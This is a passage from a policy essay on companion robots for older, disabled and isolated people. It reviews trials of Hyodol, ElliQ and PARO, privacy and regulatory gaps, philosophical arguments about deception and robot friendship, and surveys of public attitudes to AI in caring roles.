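In *Mysterious cohabitation with socially assistive robots among three underserved groups*, Lee, Baek and Park (2026) studied a version of Hyodol with ChatGPT-3.5 added. They chose 12 people who talked to it regularly and recorded their conversations for eight months. Four were older adults, four were middle-aged men on low incomes and four had disabilities. At first, all of them gave the doll short commands, such as telling it to sing. After a few months they were greeting it, confiding in it and asking how it was.

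Participants did not consistently become less lonely as they grew attached to Hyodol. Some of the older and disabled participants became slightly less lonely, but several of the middle-aged men, who talked to Hyodol the most, stayed as lonely as before or became lonelier. The study included only four of these men and had no control group, so the doll may not have affected their loneliness. Lee and colleagues suggest that a closer bond can make someone more aware of what a robot cannot provide, such as a job or a reconciliation with family. The result is still a reason not to treat heavy use as success, the way ElliQ's promoters did.

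Yoon, Lee and Sohn (2026) interviewed older Hyodol users for *Dual impacts of anthropomorphic relationships with companion robots at home* and found comfort and mental stimulation alongside excessive dependence, frustration and anxiety about mutual care. That anxiety is unsurprising when a doll seems to need its owner. A woman who believes it waits for her all day might cut short a visit to a friend, which would be a real loss even if she enjoyed coming home.

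Lee and colleagues collected the dolls when their study ended. One older participant had told hers, "I feel lonely without you." A local government that cancels its contract could take the dolls away from hundreds of people at once, so schemes like these need a plan for withdrawal as much as Replika did.

### Who listens, and who does the extra work

Hyodol sends information about its user to relatives and welfare workers, which is much of its appeal to local governments. South Korea recorded more than 3,920 "lonely deaths" in 2024, in which people died alone and nobody found them for some time. Semafor's *ChatGPT-powered dolls are becoming caregivers in South Korea* (2025) describes the dolls as a first line of defence for carers who can't be with every client all day.

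The same monitoring means that what people confide to the doll is not private. Participants in the study by Lee and colleagues talked to it without fear of being judged, while a web-based system recorded every exchange and researchers listened to the audio. They had consented to this, but a man who signed a consent form in April may not be thinking of it in October when he tells the doll that he is sick and tired. According to Malay Mail, the company uses voice recordings to train its chatbot, and users agree in advance to share certain health-related recordings with their welfare workers. A local government could reduce the intrusion by receiving only alerts and the answers to health questions.

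Alerts also create work. *Detection of depression risk among older adults using home-deployed socially assistive robots* describes a model that screens Hyodol users from their usage data. It catches most people at risk but raises many false alarms. If 180 of 1,000 users were at risk, and the model flagged 90% of them along with half of everyone else, welfare workers would have to follow up 572 people, 410 of whom would not be at risk. In the smart-speaker scheme, the system recorded three calls for help, but it had misheard the user each time. Carers in that scheme felt less like the only source of support, but their overall burden did not fall significantly.

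Carers' burden fell in the Japanese PARO trial, but this finding was based on how burdensome they rated residents' symptoms, not on hours saved. Someone still had to charge the robot seal, bring it out and make sure everyone had a turn.

### Medical device, machine or household product

Public agencies can buy a companion robot that no safety regulator has approved for companionship. In the United States, PARO is a biofeedback device in class 2, the middle of three classes of medical device. The FDA lets makers sell some battery-powered biofeedback devices for relaxation without prior review, so PARO's class doesn't show that the agency examined trials in people with dementia. ElliQ and Hyodol can stay outside US medical device law, as companion apps do, if their makers don't claim that the robots treat depression.

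The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, may cover robots with powered moving parts. It requires makers to deal with dangers such as crushing and electric shock. It also mentions psychological stress caused by interacting with a machine, so an inspector could in principle consider that too. PARO has moving flippers and ElliQ has a moving head, although ElliQ might be exempt under the exclusions for household and information-technology equipment. A doll with no powered parts would fall under general product-safety law.

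ISO 13482, an international safety standard for personal care robots, is also poorly suited to companion robots. Its 2014 edition concentrates on robots that fetch things, support a person's movements or carry someone, and it excludes medical devices and toys. An engineer can use it to set a safe speed or force for an arm that helps someone out of bed. But it has no test for whether a year of conversation with ElliQ, which stays on a table, leaves someone more isolated.

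The EU AI Act would add few requirements for a companion robot that does not read emotions from the face or voice, although its ban on exploiting vulnerabilities due to age protects older people as well as children.

### Whether New York's companion laws reach ElliQ

New York's 2025 companion law appears to cover ElliQ, which the state itself gives away. ElliQ remembers what its owner has told it, asks unprompted how they feel and keeps up a dialogue about their life, which are the three behaviours in the law's definition. None of the business exemptions fits. Its maker, Intuition Robotics, would therefore have to follow the law's rules on suicidal users and regular reminders. It is less clear whether the Office for the Aging has the same duties, since the law covers anyone who "provides" a companion but seems to be written for private businesses.

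The definition in S9051B, the state's 2026 law on chatbots for minors, also seems broad enough to cover the newer ElliQ. If so, ElliQ could not ask an 85-year-old widow about her mood unprompted, or use what she told it the day before, without an age check. The Office for the Aging already knows how old its clients are, so the attorney general could solve this by accepting the agency's records. PARO falls outside both laws because it neither generates language nor asks questions.

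### Deception and the replacement of care

The best-known objection to these robots does not depend on trial results. Robert Sparrow and Linda Sparrow argued in *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006) that older people need others to care about them, and that a robot cannot care about anyone. Someone who feels loved by a robot is therefore mistaken, and even if the feeling is pleasant, she still lacks the love she wanted. The Sparrows also expected institutions short of money to replace staff with robots, which would remove the human contact that residents still had.

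Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey, in *Granny and the Robots* (2012), shared the concerns about deception and lost human contact, and added others about privacy, liberty, control and treating old people like children. They still thought some robots could help if the benefits outweighed these harms and older people had a say in how others used the robots.

One reply to the charge of deception is that users know the robot is a machine. Adults cry at films without believing that anyone has died, and a woman can enjoy knitting a hat for Hyodol without believing it is alive. This is probably right for many users, but some evidence suggests otherwise. The older Koreans interviewed for Inquirer's *Can AI robots replace family?* called their robots "human" or "family" rather than machines or dolls. People also call their dogs family, so that word may express affection without any false belief, but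 "human" is harder to explain this way.

The reply is weakest for people with dementia, who may not be able to remember that PARO is a robot. Defenders can say that comfort matters more than accuracy for someone who is frightened every afternoon. Relatives in the Australian trial did not find the robot demeaning and enjoyed watching a family member talk to it as though it were a pet. But the researchers interviewed only 20 relatives, and a daughter's approval does not show that her father would have approved before he became ill. A care home could ask people whether they would want a robot like PARO while they are still able to answer.

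The Sparrows' argument also depends on what makes a life go well. A comforting illusion does a person little harm if only her experiences matter, but if it matters that her relationships are real, she loses something even if she never notices. No trial can settle which view is right, but an authority can respect both by offering the robot as a choice and not programming it to claim feelings it doesn't have. The robot could still provide reminders, songs and conversation.

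Whether robots replace human care is partly a factual question. Bang Chun-ja, a 78-year-old Hyodol user, has limited contact with her daughter, who lives far away and has health problems. If she would otherwise be alone, the doll doesn't replace anyone. But the nurse who recommended it to her worries that families will visit less once they think a device is looking after their parents. Murayama and Takase measured contact with friends and relatives and found no significant change, but a four-week study with 34 people in each group could easily miss a gradual decline. A local government could check this cheaply by recording visits from staff and asking about visits from family before and after it delivers the dolls.

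### What acceptance shows

Officials welcome these robots partly because of their stated purpose. Reminding someone to take her tablets and noticing that she has not moved since yesterday are bounded tasks, which officials can defend without having to endorse artificial love. But a smart speaker can do both, and people in the Korean speaker scheme used theirs on a median of 184 out of 214 days. Monitoring is therefore a good reason to buy some device, but a weaker reason to buy one that says it loves its owner.

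Supervision also matters, because a welfare worker who sees that a Hyodol user has stopped eating can visit her, and no one does this for a Replika user. But the worker supervises the person's health and knows little about the person's relationship with the robot unless she reads the conversations. The lonelier men in the study by Lee and colleagues had social workers who offered case management and monitoring throughout.

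Users' age probably matters a lot to legislators, who treat an 80-year-old as an adult entitled to her own choices. China's measures encourage companions for older people while banning virtual partners for minors. But age is a poor guide to vulnerability. A bereaved man with early dementia may be easier to mislead than a healthy 17-year-old, and in the PARO trial relatives or guardians signed the consent forms.

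The most awkward explanation is financial. A purchaser that hopes to spend less on nursing homes or make up for a shortage of care workers has a reason to believe good news about a product, while a regulator gains nothing by approving a bad one. New York's Office for the Aging chose ElliQ, paid for it and helped to announce its success. It continued the programme in light of a figure that nobody could interpret without knowing what question was asked and how many people answered it.

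This is poor evidence that public bodies accept companions because they have found them safe. The trials have not revealed serious harm, and the robots may well help, but officials accepted them before they could know how much good they do. Buying robots without good evidence tracks risk no better than adopting strict rules without it.

Purchasers could get better evidence at little cost. New York had 834 devices for millions of older residents. It could have drawn lots among lonely applicants, given ElliQ to the winners and offered it to the others six months later, much as the Japanese researchers did with BOCCO emo. Comparing ElliQ with a smart speaker or a weekly call from a volunteer would have been even more useful. In October 2026 the Sealy Center on Aging in Texas described, in *The Future of Aging at Home Starts Here*, a new initiative that brings experts together to evaluate technology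 for isolation and other problems of old age. An initiative like this could run such a comparison before a state orders devices.

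## Surveys and experiments on machines in social roles

In 2012, 60% of people in the European Union wanted to ban robots from caring for children, older people and disabled people. Some public bodies now buy robots to help with that work. Objections based on novelty should fade as people get used to the machines, while objections of principle should survive both familiarity and proof that the machines do the job well. Surveys and experiments can partly separate the two, although nearly all their participants are members of the public rather than regulators.

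### Dread and the unknown

*Perception of risk* (1987), by the American psychologist Paul Slovic, reviews studies of how people judge hazards. In one study, small groups of Americans ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, ranked nuclear power first, while fifteen professional risk assessors ranked it 20th. The professionals' judgements closely followed each hazard's annual deaths. The other groups could estimate those deaths fairly well when asked, so their rankings differed because they counted other things as part of risk rather than because they didn't know the death tolls.

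Researchers asked people to rate 81 hazards on 18 characteristics and looked for ratings that rose and fell together. Most of the characteristics reduced to two scales, dread and unknown risk. Hazards score high on dread if people feel unable to control them, if they could kill or cause a catastrophe, or if the people who bear the risk don't get the benefit. They score high on unknown risk if they are new, poorly understood by science, hard to observe or slow to cause harm. Nuclear accidents scored high on both scales, microwave ovens only on unknown risk, and handguns only on dread.

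No survey appears to have placed AI companions and benefits software on these scales. The following placement is only an illustration:

| Characteristic | Scale | Benefits software | AI companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Dread | A claimant can't avoid it | A user can delete it, unless she is dependent on it |
| Deaths | Dread | Few people expect any | Teenagers' suicides are the best-known cases |
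| Who gains and who loses | Dread | The state saves money and claimants bear the errors | The user gets both the comfort and the risk |
| Visibility of harm | Unknown | A letter demands a sum of money | Friends drop away over months |
| Novelty | Unknown | It resembles ordinary paperwork | Few people had one ten years ago |

The companion clearly scores higher on the unknown scale. The two are closer on dread than their reputations suggest, because Robodebt was involuntary and unfair. The public learned this only after the debt notices had gone out.

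Slovic found that people most wanted governments to strictly regulate the hazards they dreaded. How unknown a hazard seemed mattered much less, so his findings support the unfamiliarity explanation less than people often assume. By that reasoning, a child's death would create more pressure for a law than the novelty of talking to a machine. Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist, later argued that the dread and unknown scales explain average ratings of hazards much better than they explain why some people worry more than others. He could predict people's judgements better by also asking whether a hazard was immoral or interfered with nature, which is close to asking whether they objected to it on principle.

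### Five years of questions about robots

The 60% figure comes from Eurobarometer's *Public Attitudes Towards Robots* (2012), part of a series of surveys run for the European Commission. Interviewers questioned 26,751 people at home in 27 countries. Fewer people wanted robots banned from education (34%) or healthcare (27%). Robohub's *What does the UK public think about robots?* reports that 61% in Britain wanted robots kept out of care, but only 11% wanted them kept out of domestic use. So most respondents objected to what a robot might do in the house rather than to having one there.

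The survey's wording limits what we can conclude. One answer covered the care of children, older people and disabled people, so a parent who rejected robots for childcare might still have accepted one that helped her elderly father. The interviewers had also described robots as factory helpers, cleaners or rescuers, so respondents probably weren't picturing a companion robot like PARO.

Gnambs and Appel, in *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, compared the 2012 survey with those of 2014 and 2017, using answers from 80,396 people in all. The nearest later equivalent to the ban question asked how comfortable people felt about a robot providing "services and companionship to elderly and infirm people". The researchers compared it with three other jobs:

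| Question, scored from 0 to 9 | 2012 | 2014 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General view of robots | 6.20 | 6.01 | 5.79 |
| Robot helping you at work | 5.09 | 5.00 | 4.17 |
| Robot caring for elderly or infirm people | not asked | 3.44 | 3.34 |
| Robot operating on you | 2.90 | 2.99 | 3.19 |
| Travelling in a driverless car | not asked | 2.71 | 2.87 |

Views of care robots fell only slightly, by about 0.03 standard deviations. People became slightly more favorable toward robot surgeons and driverless cars, and much less favorable toward robot colleagues. Familiarity alone does not seem to make people more accepting, since workplace robots lost support even though they were the kind Europeans were most likely to meet or read about. Gnambs and Appel suspect that news about lost jobs turned people against workplace robots.

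The series is a poor test of how familiarity affects attitudes to care robots, because hardly anyone in Europe acquired one between 2014 and 2017. Each wave also questioned different people, so nobody knows whether those who did meet a care robot changed their minds. The series ends before chatbots could hold a convincing conversation. Its most useful finding may be that older respondents were slightly less comfortable than younger ones with robots caring for older people, so the enthusiasm of public purchasers did not come from the people who would receive the robots.

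In 2014, 82% of people with experience of robots had a positive view of them, compared with 60% of those without, according to Robohub's *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU but declining*. But the positive view may have come before the experience, since someone who dislikes robots is unlikely to buy a robot vacuum cleaner.

### Dating advice from an algorithm

People can also reject a machine because they think it will do the job badly. *Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) summarises six experiments on this, two in the field with more than 56,000 people and four online with about 1,400. In one field study, people saw advertisements for either financial or dating advice, from either a human adviser or an algorithm. For financial advice, 1.8% clicked on the human's advertisement and 1.6% on the algorithm's. For dating advice, the figures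 were 2.1% and 0.5%.

The researchers attribute the gap to how objective a task seems. People trust algorithms more with tasks that seem to depend on measurable facts than with tasks that seem to need intuition or feeling. To test this, they asked people to use an algorithm's forecast of a stock index. Half read that share prices depend on numerical indicators, and half that prices depend on feelings. Reliance on the algorithm scored 0.41 in the first group and 0.22 in the second for the same task. The gap nearly closed, to 0.40 and 0.36, when people had first read that algorithms can compose music and understand emotions.

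This doubt is about competence and can be overcome. It also gives companies a commercial reason to make a chatbot seem human, which New York will stop them from doing for minors. The doubt seems to have weakened since 2019. The Oxford Internet Institute surveyed 2,000 British adults in 2026 and found that people trusted language models for advice on topics including personal relationships. A quarter of regular users looked to them for meaningful conversation. An advertisement and a survey measure different things, so the size of the change is unknown, but the 2019 dating result seems very unlikely to hold now.

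Not clicking on an advertisement also doesn't show that a person wants the advertised service regulated. Someone may prefer a human matchmaker without objecting to a neighbour using an app.

### When the machine is better and cheaper

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School designed a survey to separate doubts about AI's performance from objections in principle. They asked 2,357 US adults about a sample of occupations from a list of 940, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Participants rated each occupation twice, first with AI as it was in 2025 and then with an imagined AI that did the job better and more cheaply than people. A separate scale measured whether they thought using AI in the job was wrong regardless of the benefits.

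With existing AI, the public supported automating 30% of the occupations. With the superior AI, support rose to 58%. Another 12% of occupations stayed off limits however good the machine was, which leaves about 30% where people remained unpersuaded without finding the idea repugnant. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) lists the highest and lowest scores for repugnance, on a scale from 1 to 7:

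| Most repugnant | Score | Least repugnant | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | File clerks | 2.17 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges and similar officials | 5.62 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Athletes | 5.52 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |

The order within each column means little. The survey produced 23,570 ratings, only about 25 per occupation, so an average could easily be off by half a point. But the gap of more than three points between a childcare worker and a file clerk is far too large to be chance.

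The example of athletes most clearly suggests that people were considering more than danger, since a robot sprinter would hurt nobody. People watch a race to see what a human body can do, and a faster machine can't show them that. Someone might likewise feel that a friend has to be human.

In the United States, administrative law judges hear many appeals about public benefits, and people found an AI judge about as repugnant as an AI therapist. The public's objections therefore do not follow the distinction between bounded tasks and open-ended company. Deciding whether someone owes the government money can seem like a judge's work or a file clerk's, depending on whether we think about the claimant or the arithmetic. Robodebt's designers treated it as clerical work. If the public saw it that way too, that description may have protected the scheme from objections more than its narrowness did.

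The survey is an imperfect guide to attitudes toward AI companions. "Friend" is not an occupation, so childcare and therapy are only the nearest substitutes. Some respondents may also not have believed that an AI could be better than a human therapist, and their doubts about its performance would then look like objections on principle. Replacing a childcare worker also takes away someone's job, which isn't true of providing an AI companion to a man who sees nobody.

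### People who object to all of it

A study by de Mello and colleagues complicates the idea that people have special objections to artificial relationships. According to their summary in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), most opponents of AI would not change their view even if AI proved safe and beneficial. People who scored one standard deviation higher on moral opposition used AI 42% less, and the opposition preceded the behaviour by up to 573 days.

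The researchers asked about AI art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions, and found a single underlying attitude across the answers. People who thought AI art was morally wrong tended to think the same of AI legal tools and romantic companions. An objection that broad can't explain why anyone would approve a toll camera but ban an AI companion.

This is compatible with what Friis and Riley found, because one study compares people and the other compares roles. Some people may object to AI in every role, while nearly everybody objects more to an AI priest than to an AI clerk. Similarly, some people are unusually afraid of heights, but everyone fears cliffs more than ladders.

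In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 US adults about 100 uses of AI, from romance with a robot to criminal sentencing. Each participant rated 12 uses, so about 70 people judged each one. The shares of people who called a use risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability predicted its average acceptability very well. Risk and benefit concern consequences, while dishonesty and unnaturalness are closer to matters of principle. Benefit claimants in Australia and the Netherlands had most reason to complain of reduced accountability.

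People with more experience of AI found its uses more acceptable. As with the robots, the survey doesn't show whether experience changed their minds or whether people who already approved of AI used it more.

### People who have tried a companion

De Freitas (2025), in *Why Most Resist AI Companions*, reports that people already believe AI companions are more available and less judgmental than human ones, but don't regard the relationship as real because they think a machine can't care about anybody. The researchers decided who talked to a companion, so they could test whether the experience changed people's views. It made people more accepting by improving their opinion of what the companion could do, but did not change their belief that the machine was incapable of mutual care.

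This is the most direct evidence on whether unfamiliarity explains the resistance, and it partly supports that explanation. Some of the resistance came from unfamiliarity and faded after a conversation. The rest is what we would expect if people objected on principle, though a short study session gives them far less exposure than a year with Replika.

*The Moral Threshold of AI Companionship and Desired Governance* (McStay and Bakir, 2025) reports a survey of 2,073 British adults. Respondents recognised that companions might reduce loneliness but worried about emotional dependence, deception and the effects on children. Most wanted regulation. Younger adults were more familiar with companions and more open to them, and this openness could be due to familiarity or simply to being young.

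The same two researchers then surveyed teenagers. For *UK national survey on teen AI companion user attitudes*, a polling company questioned 1,009 users aged 13 to 18 in November 2025. "Companion" covered any AI that they used as one, and 78% named ChatGPT, according to McStay (2026), in *Intimate Functionality*. Bangor University's *New report shines a light on how teenagers are using AI companions* (2026) gives the main results:

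- 53% trusted the information and advice they got at least moderately, and 13% distrusted it.
- 52% had confided something serious to an AI at least once, while 44% would never choose an AI over a person for a serious matter.
- 44% found the conversations less satisfying than those with friends, and 32% found them more satisfying.
- 67% reported no effect on their friendships, 26% thought AI was helping them make friends, and 7% thought it was replacing some.
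- 56% believed that these systems can think or understand, but 77% thought it false that they can feel.

Many of these teenagers will confide in a machine without needing it to feel anything. That weakens the common assumption that users become attached because they mistake software for a person, although they could still be confused in subtler ways. Parents may overestimate how often children make that basic mistake. In another British survey, Internet Matters found that six in ten parents worried that their children believed chatbots were real people.

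The Bangor figures are less alarming than the court cases, but they rely on teenagers' own accounts, and a teenager who has slowly stopped seeing friends may not blame ChatGPT. About 70 of those questioned (7%) did notice AI replacing friendships. The researchers asked only users these questions, so we can't know whether other teenagers stayed away because they disapproved, were lonely in ways that AI didn't help, or had never thought of trying it.

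### Can a machine be a friend?

If people still resist a machine after they are familiar with it and it performs well, unfamiliarity and fear of a bad product become weaker explanations, and a principled objection becomes more likely, though not certain. Moral objections can also fade, but too slowly for a survey to detect. Many Americans in the early nineteenth century thought life insurance indecent because it put a price on death, but their grandchildren bought it without hesitation. A feeling that something is wrong also needs a supporting argument before it can justify a law.

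The usual argument against machines as friends is that a friend has to care about you, and Robert and Linda Sparrow argued that no robot can.

In *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher uses Aristotle's distinction between friends who are useful to each other, friends who enjoy each other's company, and friends who admire each other and wish each other well for their own sake. Robots can plainly be useful and pleasant, and Danaher argues that they could be friends of the third kind too. We can't look inside a human friend to check that she cares, so we judge by how she behaves over the years. If a robot behaved the same way for as long, we would have the same grounds for concluding that it cares. Danaher calls this view ethical behaviourism. To the objection that robots are not our equals, he replies that human friends are often unequal too. Even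 if these arguments fail, he says, a robot that is merely useful and pleasant can still add something to a life that has human friends in it.

The behaviourist step seems the weakest. A person's behaviour is good evidence that she cares partly because nobody built her to act that way. When a company has trained a system to sound affectionate, and earns more if the user stays, we would expect affectionate words whether or not the system cares. Another objection is that a friend's staying means something because she could leave, whereas an AI companion stays for as long as the company supports it.

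Today's products would also struggle to pass Danaher's own test. Replika's companions changed character overnight in February 2023, and a person who did that for no reason would not seem like a good friend. Danaher's argument defends a machine that someone might build, so it is a reason not to ban artificial friendship permanently, but a poor defence of any particular app.

Rejecting Danaher's case is not enough to justify a ban. Adults are free to spend their evenings on inferior things, so an objection of principle also has to explain why the state should intervene in this one. A critic might answer that children are still learning what friendship is, or that if enough people settle for machines, those who want human friends will have fewer to choose from. Both answers are plausible, but they rely on predictions of harm that could turn out false, which makes the objection partly an argument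 from risk.

Most people do not seem to regard AI as a friend in Aristotle's third sense. In the survey by Eriksson and colleagues, respondents rated thanking an AI assistant the most acceptable of 100 acts. They also accepted shutting down an AI that claimed to be conscious and asked to go on existing.

### What regulators themselves think

None of these studies surveyed regulators, and there is very little evidence about officials' own attitudes. Slovic's experts judged risk more in line with death rates than the public did, but there were only 15 of them and they were professional risk assessors. A legislator facing an election may judge risk more like the League of Women Voters members whom Slovic surveyed as part of the public.

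Regulators' actions provide some indirect evidence, but it is mixed. The European Commission has known since 2012, from a survey it commissioned, that most Europeans wanted robots banned from care. The AI Act contains no such ban, and in its 2026 review the Commission refused to count novelty or public concern as a risk. European officials therefore did not simply turn the public's unease into law.

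In June 2026 the British government announced that it would ban "romantic companion" chatbots for under-18s and restrict similar intimate features on other chatbots. In the Bangor survey, advice was teenagers' most common reason for using companions, and romance and sex came last, at around 5%, so how teenagers use AI probably doesn't explain why the government began with romance. It may object in principle to artificial lovers for children, or it may have judged that romance does the most damage to the few who want it, as the American lawsuits suggest. McStay thinks the real danger is confusion about whether the system cares, and he wants regulators to adopt a technical standard on artificial empathy. He chaired the group that wrote the standard, so he is not a neutral judge of it.

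Researchers could give a few hundred agency staff and legislators the same injury and death figures, telling half that the product was a companion and half that it was benefits software. They could then ask what each official would do about it. If officials chose stricter measures for the companion, something other than the recorded harm would be influencing them. Telling some of the companion group that the product had been on sale for twenty years would show how much of the difference was due to unfamiliarity.
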